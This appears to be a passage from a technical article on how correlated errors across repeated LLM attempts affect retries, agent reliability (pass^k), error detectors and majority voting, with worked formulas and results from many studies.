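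In a follow-up test, Zhang and colleagues sent each request twelve times in one format. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times to each of the 30 questions, including five it got wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer on one question, and Terra on six. The exact values of ρ are uncertain with only 30 questions, but current models can clearly be as repetitive on short judgments as the small models Liu tested.

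### Agents that run the same task repeatedly

Agents might be expected to vary more, since a run involves many steps and a different choice at any of them can change the result. Benchmarks for agents often report pass^k, the probability that k runs at the same task all succeed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one of several studies that use this measure, gives it as θ^k for independent runs at a single task with success rate θ. Across a benchmark, pass^k is the mean of θ^k, which is higher than s^k, where s is the mean success rate, whenever tasks differ in difficulty.

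The value for two runs determines ρ, because pass^2 is the mean of θ²:

ρ = (pass^2 − s²) / (s(1 − s))

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines pass^k, when k is the total number of runs, as the share of tasks on which every run succeeds. This is much stricter than average success. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run of every task would be expected to succeed in all of 20 independent runs on only about 12% of tasks.

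*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) has the largest set of repeated runs on current models, with 20 runs on each of 507 tasks that simulate business workflows. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of its runs. If every run had succeeded independently with that probability, all 20 runs would have succeeded on about 2 tasks in 100,000. They actually did on 46.9% of tasks (pass^20). Together, the success rate and pass^20 limit ρ to between about 0.6 and 0.97.

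Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 was less consistent. It solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, but only 17.6% in all 20 (its pass^20). It therefore had both successes and failures on more than three quarters of the tasks. Retrying with a reliable checker helps on such tasks, but not on those an agent fails in all 20 runs.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives a direct estimate of ρ for an agent. A Claude Sonnet agent attempted 87 tasks five times each. Its scores had a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so ρ was 0.143/0.183, or 0.78. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Because it failed 81% of its runs, the correlation made little difference to a retry, which would fail about 96% of the time after a first failure.

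In a second set of runs, with the same settings on 50 of those tasks, results varied between runs on 23 tasks. A random selection of 50 would have contained about 13 such tasks, so either the selection favoured unstable tasks or the agent's behaviour had changed between the two sets. If the behaviour had changed, neither one fixed success rate per task nor a single ρ would describe both sets.

Benchmarks with few runs can also be easy to misread. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, used three runs per task. In one category, GPT-6 Astra had the same pass^3 as pass@3, so on each task it succeeded either on all three runs or on none. In another, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, which *DMAIC-Bench* presents as evidence that poor performance persists across attempts. But pass^3 would also be zero if an agent succeeded on two of three runs at every task,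 so it doesn't show that the extra attempts never helped unless pass@3 is zero too.

There is little data on ρ for agents, especially on tasks that take hours, where every extra run is expensive. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which collected 10 runs on each of 500 tasks, criticizes many studies for reporting only a success rate, often from a single run. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes running each task repeatedly to separate the variation between runs from the variation between tasks.

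### Effective sample size and its misuse

Survey researchers face a similar problem when they interview several people from one household. Members of a household tend to resemble each other, so ten interviews in one home reveal less about a country than ten in separate homes. Attempts at one question resemble each other in the same way, and Bay and Yearick use the survey researchers' formula to calculate an effective sample size:

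n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size of n correlated attempts is the number of independent attempts that would measure the average success rate equally precisely. As n grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same question. At a ρ of 0.5, ten attempts at a question have an effective sample size of 1.8, and more attempts cannot raise it above 2.

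Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, a model's average success rate on questions of this kind is 0.8, and ρ is 0.5. One attempt per question measures that average with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Ten attempts per question reduce it to 1.3 points, and unlimited attempts would leave it just under 1.3. A single attempt at each of 1,000 questions would be as precise as unlimited attempts at 500. Adding questions is therefore usually a better way to make the average more precise than adding attempts.

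Retries beyond n_eff are still useful, because each attempt on a fixed question is a new independent chance, and a correct answer can appear on the hundredth attempt. The table shows the difference this makes for the beta distribution with a 10% failure rate and a ρ of 0.5. The third column gives the number of questions out of 10,000 that would remain unsolved if n attempts were equivalent to n_eff independent ones, and the fourth gives the correct number.

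| Attempts | Effective sample size | Unsolved, if it counted retries | Unsolved, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 464 | 550 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 152 | 132 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 105 | 17 |

The misreading is too optimistic for two attempts and far too pessimistic for a hundred. If the model always failed on some questions, the misreading could be too optimistic even at a hundred attempts, because those questions would remain unsolved. The effective sample size depends only on ρ, while the result of many retries depends on how many questions have a success rate at or near zero.

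The value of n_eff is also not the number of useful votes, although Nitarach uses it that way, calculating that eight attempts at a ρ of 0.3 amount to 2.6 effective votes. Suppose a model answers half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly 99% of the time and the other half 55% of the time. Its ρ is 0.27, so the ceiling on n_eff, 1/ρ, is 3.7. A majority of three independent votes, each with the model's average accuracy of 77%, would be right about 87% of the time, and adding a fourth, with ties broken at random, would not help. Yet with enough votes from this model, the majority would be right on practically every question, because the model answers each one correctly more often than not. Bay and Yearick explicitly apply the 1/ρ ceiling only to estimating an average and treat voting separately.

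### Why ρ depends on the mix of questions

In the measurements above, each model's ρ varied with the dataset. Phi-4-mini had a higher ρ on QQP than on QNLI, while Llama 3.1-8B had a higher ρ on QNLI. This is partly because ρ depends on how many easy questions a dataset contains, even when those questions have no effect on retries.

Suppose a model always fails 10 questions and solves another 10 half the time. On these 20 questions, its average success rate is 0.25 and its ρ is 0.33. Now add 80 questions that it always solves. The average success rate rises to 0.85 and ρ rises to 0.80. But the probability that a retry fails after one failure is 0.83 in both sets, because the model never fails the added questions.

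A benchmark that leaves out easy questions can therefore give a much lower ρ than everyday use would, even with the same model and the same hard questions. Applying the benchmark's ρ to the everyday failure rate would make retries look too effective. In the example, a ρ of 0.33 and a failure rate of 0.15 would predict that a retry fails with probability 0.43, about half the true figure.

The failure rate of a retry after one failure is more useful, because it does not change when a set gains or loses questions that the model always solves. It does depend on the hard questions in the set, and for Llama-3-8B it is 0.59 on GSM8K and 0.86 on MATH. A developer can measure it for a particular system by collecting tasks on which the first attempt failed and making one fresh attempt at each. If 60 of 100 such tasks fail again, the estimate is 0.6, give or take about 0.1.

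## The same wrong answer every time

A failed retry may produce a new wrong answer or repeat the old one. The intraclass correlation ρ does not distinguish between the two, because it is calculated from scores in which every wrong answer is 0. Suppose a model answers questions A and B correctly 40% of the time each. On A, it gives six different wrong answers, each 10% of the time. On B, it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time.

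| | Question A (six wrong answers) | Question B (one wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Three attempts all fail | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Three attempts all give the same wrong answer | 0.006 | 0.216 |
| Most common answer in the long run | Correct (40%) | Wrong (60%) |

With a flawless checker, retries help equally on both questions. Without one, a vote over many samples returns the correct answer to question A but the wrong answer to question B. Disagreement is also a sign of error on question A, where three failed attempts differ from each other 97% of the time. On question B, three failed attempts always agree, so they look like a reliable answer.

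The distinction disappears on yes-or-no questions, because there is only one wrong answer to repeat.

### Self-consistent errors

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's greedy answer, the one it gives at temperature zero, with 15 samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples have the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent error otherwise. A separate language model judges whether two answers have the same meaning by checking whether each implies the other.

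Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and four sizes of Meta's Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from SciQ, which covers science, and TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or became slightly more common. The larger models therefore made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them appeared in every sample.

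A model that gives the same answer in 15 samples may still give a different one on other attempts. An answer with a probability of 95% appears in all 15 samples 46% of the time. If the other 5% of attempts were correct, 20 retries with a flawless checker would still find a correct answer 64% of the time. The low temperature also makes matching samples more likely, so a temperature of 1 would probably produce fewer self-consistent errors. A blind spot is a class of inputs on which a model fails on nearly every attempt, and a self-consistent error is therefore weaker evidence of one than it may seem.

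### Why error detectors miss them

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Software draws several samples, groups those with the same meaning, and computes −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the share of samples in group k. The result is 0 when all the samples mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings, so developers treat a high value as a sign of error.

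Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy and three other detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. Each range covers all four models and both sets of questions.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
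| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| The model's own verdict on whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The low scores for semantic entropy follow almost directly from how Tan and colleagues defined the errors. They selected errors on which 15 samples agreed, and the detector then drew 10 samples from the same model at the same temperature, so nearly all of those had to agree too. Some correct answers vary between samples, so the detector rates them as more likely to be wrong than the errors, which explains the scores below 0.5.

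The other detectors do not compare samples, so their results are more informative. The models gave self-consistent errors relatively high token probabilities, and often labeled them true when prompted to evaluate them. The trained classifier did best, so the models' internal activity does differ somewhat between these errors and correct answers. But it did worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones, and it needs access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial services do not have.

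### Wrong answers that win the vote again

A wrong answer can also recur when a system repeats an entire vote. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied votes on disaster-response plans. Each plan had to use tools from a set of 26, such as flood mapping and damage assessment, and specify which tool's output feeds into which later step. For each of 183 tasks, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B wrote 34 plans, and the most common valid plan won.

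Chen and colleagues ran this procedure twice. On 25 tasks, a wrong plan beat an available correct one in both runs, and on 24 of those tasks it was the same wrong plan. When a wrong plan won, it received about 55% of the valid votes on average, so a single new attempt would repeat it only slightly more than half the time. Voting over 34 attempts removed most of this randomness, making the wrong result almost perfectly repeatable.

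The same wrong plan won again less often under two other procedures. One used a different prompt and removed duplicate outputs before the vote, and the wrong plan won again on 15 of 19 tasks. The other varied its approach, for instance by rephrasing the task or revising earlier plans, and the wrong plan won again on 3 of 6.

Chen and colleagues report only one run of each procedure for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, so there is no comparable figure, but they do compare results between prompts. A wrong plan won the vote with the alternative prompt on 22 tasks, and the same plan won with the basic prompt on 5 of them. The equivalent figures for Qwen were 20 of 28 and 17 of 22. The low figure for GPT-4o-mini does not mean that its errors were scattered, because the two prompts mostly led to failures on different tasks. A wrong plan beat a correct one under both prompts on only four tasks,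 and it was the same plan on three of them.

Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that some errors persist when the prompt is reworded. In the study, 53 graduate students wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Many of the questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Ding calls a model confidently wrong on a question when at least 80% of its samples agree and at most 30% are correct. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question with that model.

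### What makes a model repeat an error

Tan and colleagues do not establish the causes, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. Other studies offer partial evidence for these causes and several others.

If many texts repeat a misconception, a model may learn it as firmly as a fact. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly on TriviaQA and sampled three more answers to each. All three repeated the error in four of nine cases for a DeepSeek model and two of eight for a Claude Sonnet model. The repeated errors included false claims about a boxer and the origin of the ambulance. These examples fit the explanation, but they do not show that the training data contained the false claims. Three samples are also weak evidence that a model gives the same answer every time,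 since an answer with a probability of 80% would appear in all three about half the time.

A model that lacks a fact might be expected to guess, so its wrong answers should vary between samples. Ding found that GPT-4.1 models often had no single stable wrong answer on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On multiple-choice questions, however, a preference for certain positions can make guesses look consistent. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's majority answers fell from 50% to 29%. The majority chose the same content in every order on only 35% of questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but agreement on an option can clearly reflect its position as well as its content.

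**Ambiguous questions.** If a question has two readings and the model always picks the one the user did not intend, every attempt will be wrong. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) tested early GPT models on number sequences that could continue in more than one way. The models had to give the next number and, in a separate request, the rule behind the sequence. The two answers matched in 67% to 82% of cases, compared with 9% to 15% expected if the models had chosen among valid answers at random. The test used greedy decoding, but one model's token probabilities showed substantial weight on other valid continuations, so sampling could have produced them.

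Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that ambiguity can also make answers vary. Rewording a task may help if one prompt consistently leads to the wrong reading. In one of Chen and colleagues' planning tasks, GPT-4o-mini wrongly made independent steps depend on each other. This plan got 25 of 32 votes with the basic prompt but only one of 32 with the alternative prompt. The model could evidently produce correct plans for this task, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the error.

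After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further on human preferences and on tasks with checkable answers. This post-training can concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate. Ding suggests this may be one reason why GPT-4.1's repeated answers on GPQA agreed more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1-mini (89% against 82% on average), while its majority answers were slightly less accurate (48% against 52%). Ding did not compare models before and after post-training, so the cause remains uncertain.

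Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran a more controlled experiment on a related cause. Qwen3 models can answer directly or first write out a long chain of reasoning, using the same parameters in both modes. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem in each mode and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

(sum of n_a(n_a − 1) over all wrong answers a) / (n(n − 1))

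Here n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is the number that gave the wrong answer a. The results for the 32-billion-parameter model include tests on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question.

| Problems | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPQA | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.59 | 0.77 |

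Reasoning raised the probability in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of problems. The same was true in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems on which both modes produced at least two errors, so the modes did not differ only because they failed on different problems. Both modes use a model that has already been through post-training, so the experiment isolates the effect of writing out the reasoning, not of post-training.

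Reasoning also made errors rarer. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model gave two or more wrong answers on 117 problems with reasoning off and 25 with it on. Althoubi's averages imply that at least 45 of the 117 problems had a repeated wrong answer, while at most 25 problems could have had one with reasoning on. In this case, turning reasoning off to get more varied errors would therefore also produce more repeated ones.

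**Wrong reference answers.** Mistakes in an answer key inflate the count of self-consistent errors, just as they inflate ρ. On one GPQA question in Ding's study, the key gives option B, but GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all chose D. This agreement may mean the key is wrong, although the models could also share a mistake. In the planning study, Chen and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to label 60 of the winning wrong plans, and three people then confirmed the labels. Real errors appeared in 57 plans, and the other three only listed independent steps in a different order, so faulty scoring explains few of the errors in that study. The reviewers saw the model's labels before judging, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent labels would be.

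Faulty answer keys could produce the pattern that Tan and colleagues found. Suppose a test key has 10 wrong answers, and a small model makes 100 real errors that vary between samples while a large one makes 10. If both models consistently answer the 10 miskeyed questions correctly, each appears to make 10 self-consistent errors. These false errors make up 9% of the small model's measured errors and 50% of the large model's. Tan and colleagues reviewed 300 grades by hand and found one mistake, but they appear to have checked the grading, not the reference answers.

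### Do larger and newer models make more of these errors?

Studies of later models use different measures, and their results do not support a general rule that self-consistent errors persist as models get larger. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split error into bias, which comes from a model's usual answer being wrong, and variance, which comes from departures from that answer. They tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Bias fell with size at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, so larger models had less error from consistently wrong answers. Variance fell faster than bias on easy questions and more slowly on the hardest ones. The remaining errors in larger models were therefore more repetitive on easy questions and more varied on the hardest ones, though the recorded trend on the hardest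 questions was less clear.

Graham and colleagues object to using variance's share of total error as a measure of inconsistency. A model that is right in eight of nine samples gets the maximum score of 1, because its usual answer is right and all its error counts as variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer in eight of nine samples and the right one once scores only 0.125. The share can therefore rise simply because a model becomes more accurate. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, in all three model families they examined, two samples from the largest model disagreed less often than two from the smallest. But two samples also agree when both are right, so this result does not show that wrong answers became more repetitive. The objection also does not affect the finding that bias fell.

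Ding's results are closer to the pattern Tan and colleagues reported. GPT-4.1-nano was confidently wrong in every student's run on 9% of GPQA questions, GPT-4.1-mini with direct prompts on 11% to 15%, and GPT-4.1 on 28%. A smaller test of Claude models showed no steady trend. When at least 80% of samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. The Claude test used 48 questions with ten samples each, and the models differ in generation as well as size.

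Current models still repeat errors, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did in the contract test by Zhang and colleagues. Graham and colleagues asked 16 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, 175 questions about subjects such as ethics, safety and the models themselves. Depending on the model, all 20 samples gave compatible answers on 71% to 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues did not test whether the answers were correct, but answers this consistent leave little disagreement that could reveal an error.

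### What agreement is evidence for

Agreement between samples mainly shows which answer a model gives most often, and that more samples are unlikely to change it. Stopping once samples agree can therefore save computation. In a simulation with Ding's data, a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus emerged used an average of 20 samples instead of 50, with the same error rate.

Agreement is also some evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to 5, and gives varying answers to the other 15. With enough samples, only the 85 questions it answers consistently produce unanimous answers, so a unanimous answer has a 94% chance of being correct (80/85). Further samples cannot raise that figure, because the model repeats the same wrong answers to the other five.

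How strongly agreement among samples indicates a correct answer depends on how common self-consistent errors are among the questions. In Althoubi's experiments with Qwen3, agreement ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 92% to 96% of the time on MATH-500, and 81% to 89% of the time on the other sets. In Ding's study, agreement and correctness were positively correlated in every combination of model, prompt and test, but the correlation never exceeded 0.59. On GPQA, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. A developer who uses agreement to measure confidence therefore needs to check it against known answers to similar questions.

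Agreement is a poor basis for choosing between models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models apply medical concepts across related prompts. Among models with similar medical knowledge, the more consistent ones were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict whether the model was vulnerable to mistakes about it.

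## When a majority vote helps and when it entrenches an error

Condorcet's jury theorem, the usual argument for majority voting, dates from 1785. If an odd number n of voters choose between two answers, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

As the group grows, this probability rises towards 1 if p is above 1/2 but falls towards 0 if p is below 1/2.

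One model's attempts are independent only on a fixed question, so the theorem applies to each question separately, with p equal to θ. The table shows the accuracy of a majority vote on yes-or-no questions at two success rates, and on a mixture of 60% higher-rate and 40% lower-rate questions.

| Votes | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.4 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 72.4% |
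| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 72.2% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 24.7% | 69.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

A majority vote among eleven independent voters, each right 70% of the time, would be right 92% of the time. The model in the last column has the same average accuracy, but its majority vote is most accurate with three attempts, and with eleven it is slightly less accurate than a single attempt. The first few votes mostly correct occasional errors on easy questions. After that, more votes only remove the correct answers that the model sometimes gave to hard questions.

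Real benchmarks can produce the same pattern. In 2024, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues reported that voting accuracy did not always rise with the number of calls. Bay and Yearick attribute this to the mix of easy and hard problems in a benchmark. Steady gains seem more common, at least on reasoning tests. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) found in *Best-of-∞* that accuracy generally rose with more votes, and they describe the falling curves as exceptions.

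### The limit set by the modal answer

Many questions have more than two possible answers, and a vote over many samples settles on the most common one. Bay and Yearick conclude that voting accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the most common answer is correct. They call this share a "hard ceiling", but a vote over fewer samples can exceed it. In the mixture above, accuracy is 72.4% with three votes and approaches 60% with many.

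The long-run gain over a single attempt has two parts:

gain = R × (mean failure rate on questions with a correct modal answer) − W × (mean success rate on the others)

Voting removes occasional errors on questions where the model's most common answer is correct, and occasional successes on questions where it is wrong. If the most common answer is correct on 60% of questions, with a 10% error rate per sample, and wrong on the other 40%, with a 40% success rate per sample, voting changes accuracy by 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.4, a loss of 10 percentage points.

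The beta distribution used earlier, with a 10% failure rate and a ρ of 0.5, gives a less extreme case. On yes-or-no questions, three votes would raise accuracy from 90% to 91.2%. Unlimited votes would raise it only to about 92.3%, because the model is wrong more often than right on nearly 8% of questions. Three attempts with a checker that never errs would succeed on 96.2% of questions.

An answer can win with less than half of the votes. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. With many votes, the correct answer would almost never get a majority, but it would usually get a plurality, meaning more votes than any other answer. If ties are broken at random, it would win 34% of the time with three votes and more than 99% of the time with 100. If half of the wrong attempts instead gave the same wrong answer, that answer would have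 a probability of 35% and would win given enough votes.

A weak model's most common answer can be correct even when most of its attempts are wrong. Bay and Yearick examined 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. More than half of the attempts were correct on only 20% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on 45%. More than half of the successful votes were therefore on problems that the model usually got wrong.

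The number of votes needed to find the modal answer depends mainly on its lead over the runner-up. Bay and Yearick suggest sampling about as many times as the effective number of answers, 1/Σp², where p is the probability of each answer. This can be far too few. If a model gives one answer 51% of the time and another 49%, the effective number is 2, but it takes nearly 7,000 votes for the leading answer to win 95% of the time. Such near-ties have little effect on average accuracy, since the model is right about half the time whichever answer wins.

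Komiyama and colleagues also saved samples by stopping once one answer had a clear lead, as Ding did in simulation. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, their method needed an average of three attempts per MATH-500 problem to match a fixed vote of ten, and about ten to match a fixed vote of 100.

### What ρ reveals about a three-way vote

A developer who knows a model's average success rate s and its correlation ρ can put limits on the accuracy of three votes. On a question with success rate θ, at least two of three attempts are right with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. Using the same limits on the mean of θ³ that bounded the probability of three failures, Liu derives these bounds:

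lowest accuracy = s + s(1 − s)(1 − ρ) × (2s(1 − ρ) − 1)

highest accuracy = s + s(1 − s)(1 − ρ) × (2s + 2ρ(1 − s) − 1)

Suppose single attempts are right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.2. Then s(1 − s)(1 − ρ) is 0.128, and the two brackets are 0.28 and 0.68. A majority vote of three is therefore right between 83.6% and 88.7% of the time. The next table gives the results for other values of ρ, along with the limits Liu derives for an infinite number of votes.

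| ρ | Three votes | Endless vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 83.6–88.7% | 73.8–100% |
| 0.5 | 78.4–86.4% | 64.0–96.0% |
| 0.8 | 77.8–82.9% | 73.6–86.4% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

At a ρ of 0.5, three votes could lower accuracy by 1.6 points or raise it by 6.4. The largest loss occurs if the model is always right on two thirds of questions and right 40% of the time on the rest. Voting then lowers accuracy on the remaining third to 35.2%. The largest gain occurs if the model is always wrong on a ninth of questions and right 90% of the time on the others. Voting then raises accuracy on those other questions to 97.2%, and it does no harm on the questions the model always gets wrong because there are no correct answers to discard.

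The range for a vote with unlimited samples is much wider, because a tiny change in θ can move a question across the 1/2 threshold. Suppose the model is always right on 64% of questions, always wrong on 4%, and right about half the time on the remaining 32%. Its average accuracy is 80% and its ρ is 0.5. As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy rises to 96% if the model's success rate on the 32% is just above one half, and falls to 64% if it is just below.

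Three votes are certain to beat one, whatever the distribution of θ, if the lower bound exceeds s. For a model that is right more than half the time, this requires

ρ < 1 − 1/(2s)

At 80% accuracy, voting is guaranteed to help only if ρ is below 0.375. The threshold stays below 0.5 even for a nearly perfect model, and most measured values of ρ are above 0.5. Voting may still help when ρ is above the threshold, but s and ρ alone do not guarantee it.

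Liu shows that a majority vote over three attempts must raise accuracy if pairs of attempts with one right and one wrong answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong answers. In the GSM8K test of Qwen3-14B, 23 pairs were split and 32 had two wrong answers, so the condition was not met and a gain was not guaranteed. Accuracy still rose from 91.9% with one attempt to 92.7% when Liu required a strict majority of nine votes, and to 93.3% when a plurality was enough.

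Liu proves that a three-way majority vote can raise or lower accuracy by at most half the share of split pairs. If two attempts by a model differ in correctness on only 1% of questions, the vote can change its accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

These limits apply when the correct answer needs a strict majority to win, as in yes-or-no questions. In a plurality vote among many answers, the lower limit still holds but the upper one does not, because the correct answer can win with fewer than half of the votes if the errors are spread across different wrong answers.

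### Gains measured without a checker

In a 2023 paper, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency and found that it improved accuracy on reasoning tasks. Gains were similar in later tests on mathematics, though a model sometimes produces a correct answer that loses the vote. Bay and Yearick measured the vote accuracies in the first three rows of the table, which are the levels at which accuracy stopped rising. The last row gives the result of a five-way vote from Komiyama and colleagues.

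| Test and model | Attempts per problem | One attempt right | Vote right | At least one attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 76% | 85% | 91% |

On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B produced a correct answer to practically every problem at least once, but on about an eighth of them a wrong answer was more common than the correct one. On MATH-500, the vote had settled by about 64 attempts, and the gap between coverage and voting eventually reached 43 percentage points. These gaps are hard to compare between rows because coverage keeps rising with more attempts after the vote has settled.

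In the AIME test, a majority vote over unlimited samples would have reached 90% accuracy, close to the 91% of problems that GPT-OSS-20B solved at least once in five attempts. For most problems the model could solve in a few attempts, the correct answer was therefore also its most common answer.

Komiyama and colleagues also compared voting with other ways of choosing one of the five answers. Three reward models selected a correct answer on about 80% of problems, and a language model acting as a judge did so on 81% to 83%. Choosing the answer GPT-OSS-20B seemed most certain of was no better than choosing at random. Voting did best, at 85%, although its lead over the better judging method was within the margin of error. Voting only needed correct answers to be common, while the reward models and judge had to recognise a correct solution.

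Gains are smaller on the yes-or-no tests for which Liu measured ρ. At a temperature of 1, five votes raised Llama's accuracy by 2.0 points on QNLI and 1.9 on QQP, and Phi's by 1.2 on QNLI. Accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points in the three cases with a ρ above 0.75, which were Phi on QQP and Qwen on both tests. Voting can also change which model is more accurate. With one attempt on QNLI, Phi at a temperature of 2 was 0.9 points less accurate than Llama at 0.2, but with five votes it was 1.0 points more accurate.

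Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found almost no benefit from majority voting on similar tasks. They asked 28 models to approve or reject factual claims, programs, solutions to mathematics problems, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model gave three verdicts on every item at a temperature of 0.7. Li and Hai measured loss as the share of good items rejected plus a weighted share of bad items accepted. Taking the majority of a model's three verdicts reduced this loss by only 0.001 on average, because the models mostly repeated their first verdict.

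### Twenty-five votes with no consistent gain

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consensus is Not Verification* that voting cannot replace a checker. They tested five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, taking 25 samples per question at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. All the questions had two possible answers. They included 100 from BoolQ (a test of factual knowledge), 35 from Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), and 100 on forecasting events that happened after the models' training data ended. The table gives the accuracy of one attempt and then of the vote, at a temperature of 1.0.

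| Model | BoolQ | Forecasts | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% → 61.0% | 52.6% → 53.8% | 27.3% → 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% → 79.9% | 50.1% → 49.3% | 10.1% → 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% → 80.0% | 49.3% → 45.4% | 11.7% → 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% → 77.0% | 49.8% → 50.0% | 28.2% → 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% → 69.9% | 51.8% → 52.1% | 21.4% → 20.2% |

Only GPT-OSS-20B on BoolQ gained more than three points from voting. The models did no better than a coin toss on the forecasts and much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of their modal answers must have been wrong. Voting could not be expected to help on either task.

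The question sets are too small to rule out modest gains from voting. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for a vote's accuracy is about ±8 to 10 points, and with 35 it can reach ±14. The published intervals for single attempts are narrower, about ±1.3 points for BoolQ, but that width would require 5,000 independent answers, and the BoolQ answers are repeated attempts at only 100 questions.

A fourth test, Com2Sense, asks whether everyday scenarios make sense. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on it fell from 62.5% with one attempt to 38.9% with voting. For voting to lower accuracy this much, the model would need to be right on almost 40% of its attempts, on average, at questions the vote got wrong. Many votes would then be close, and the winner would often differ between two sets of 25 attempts. But across all models, the winning answer on Com2Sense changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5%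 of cases. An error in the scoring or reporting seems more likely than such a large loss from voting.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried four other rules. One chose the answer with the highest stated confidence, one weighted votes by confidence, and one weighted votes by how popular the model expected each answer to be. The fourth, the "surprisingly popular" rule, picks the answer that receives more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose 80% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average they expect 92% to say so. The rule chooses "no", which is correct, because "no" received 20% of the votes when only 8% were expected. The rule works here because the minority who know the capital also know that most people will get it wrong.

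None of these rules improved accuracy consistently. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled the votes of all five models on Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the surprisingly popular rule's choice was correct 80% of the time. On the other tests, the opposite choice did no better than chance. The rule depends on a minority that knows both the correct answer and the majority's mistake, and the models' answers did not reliably include such a minority.

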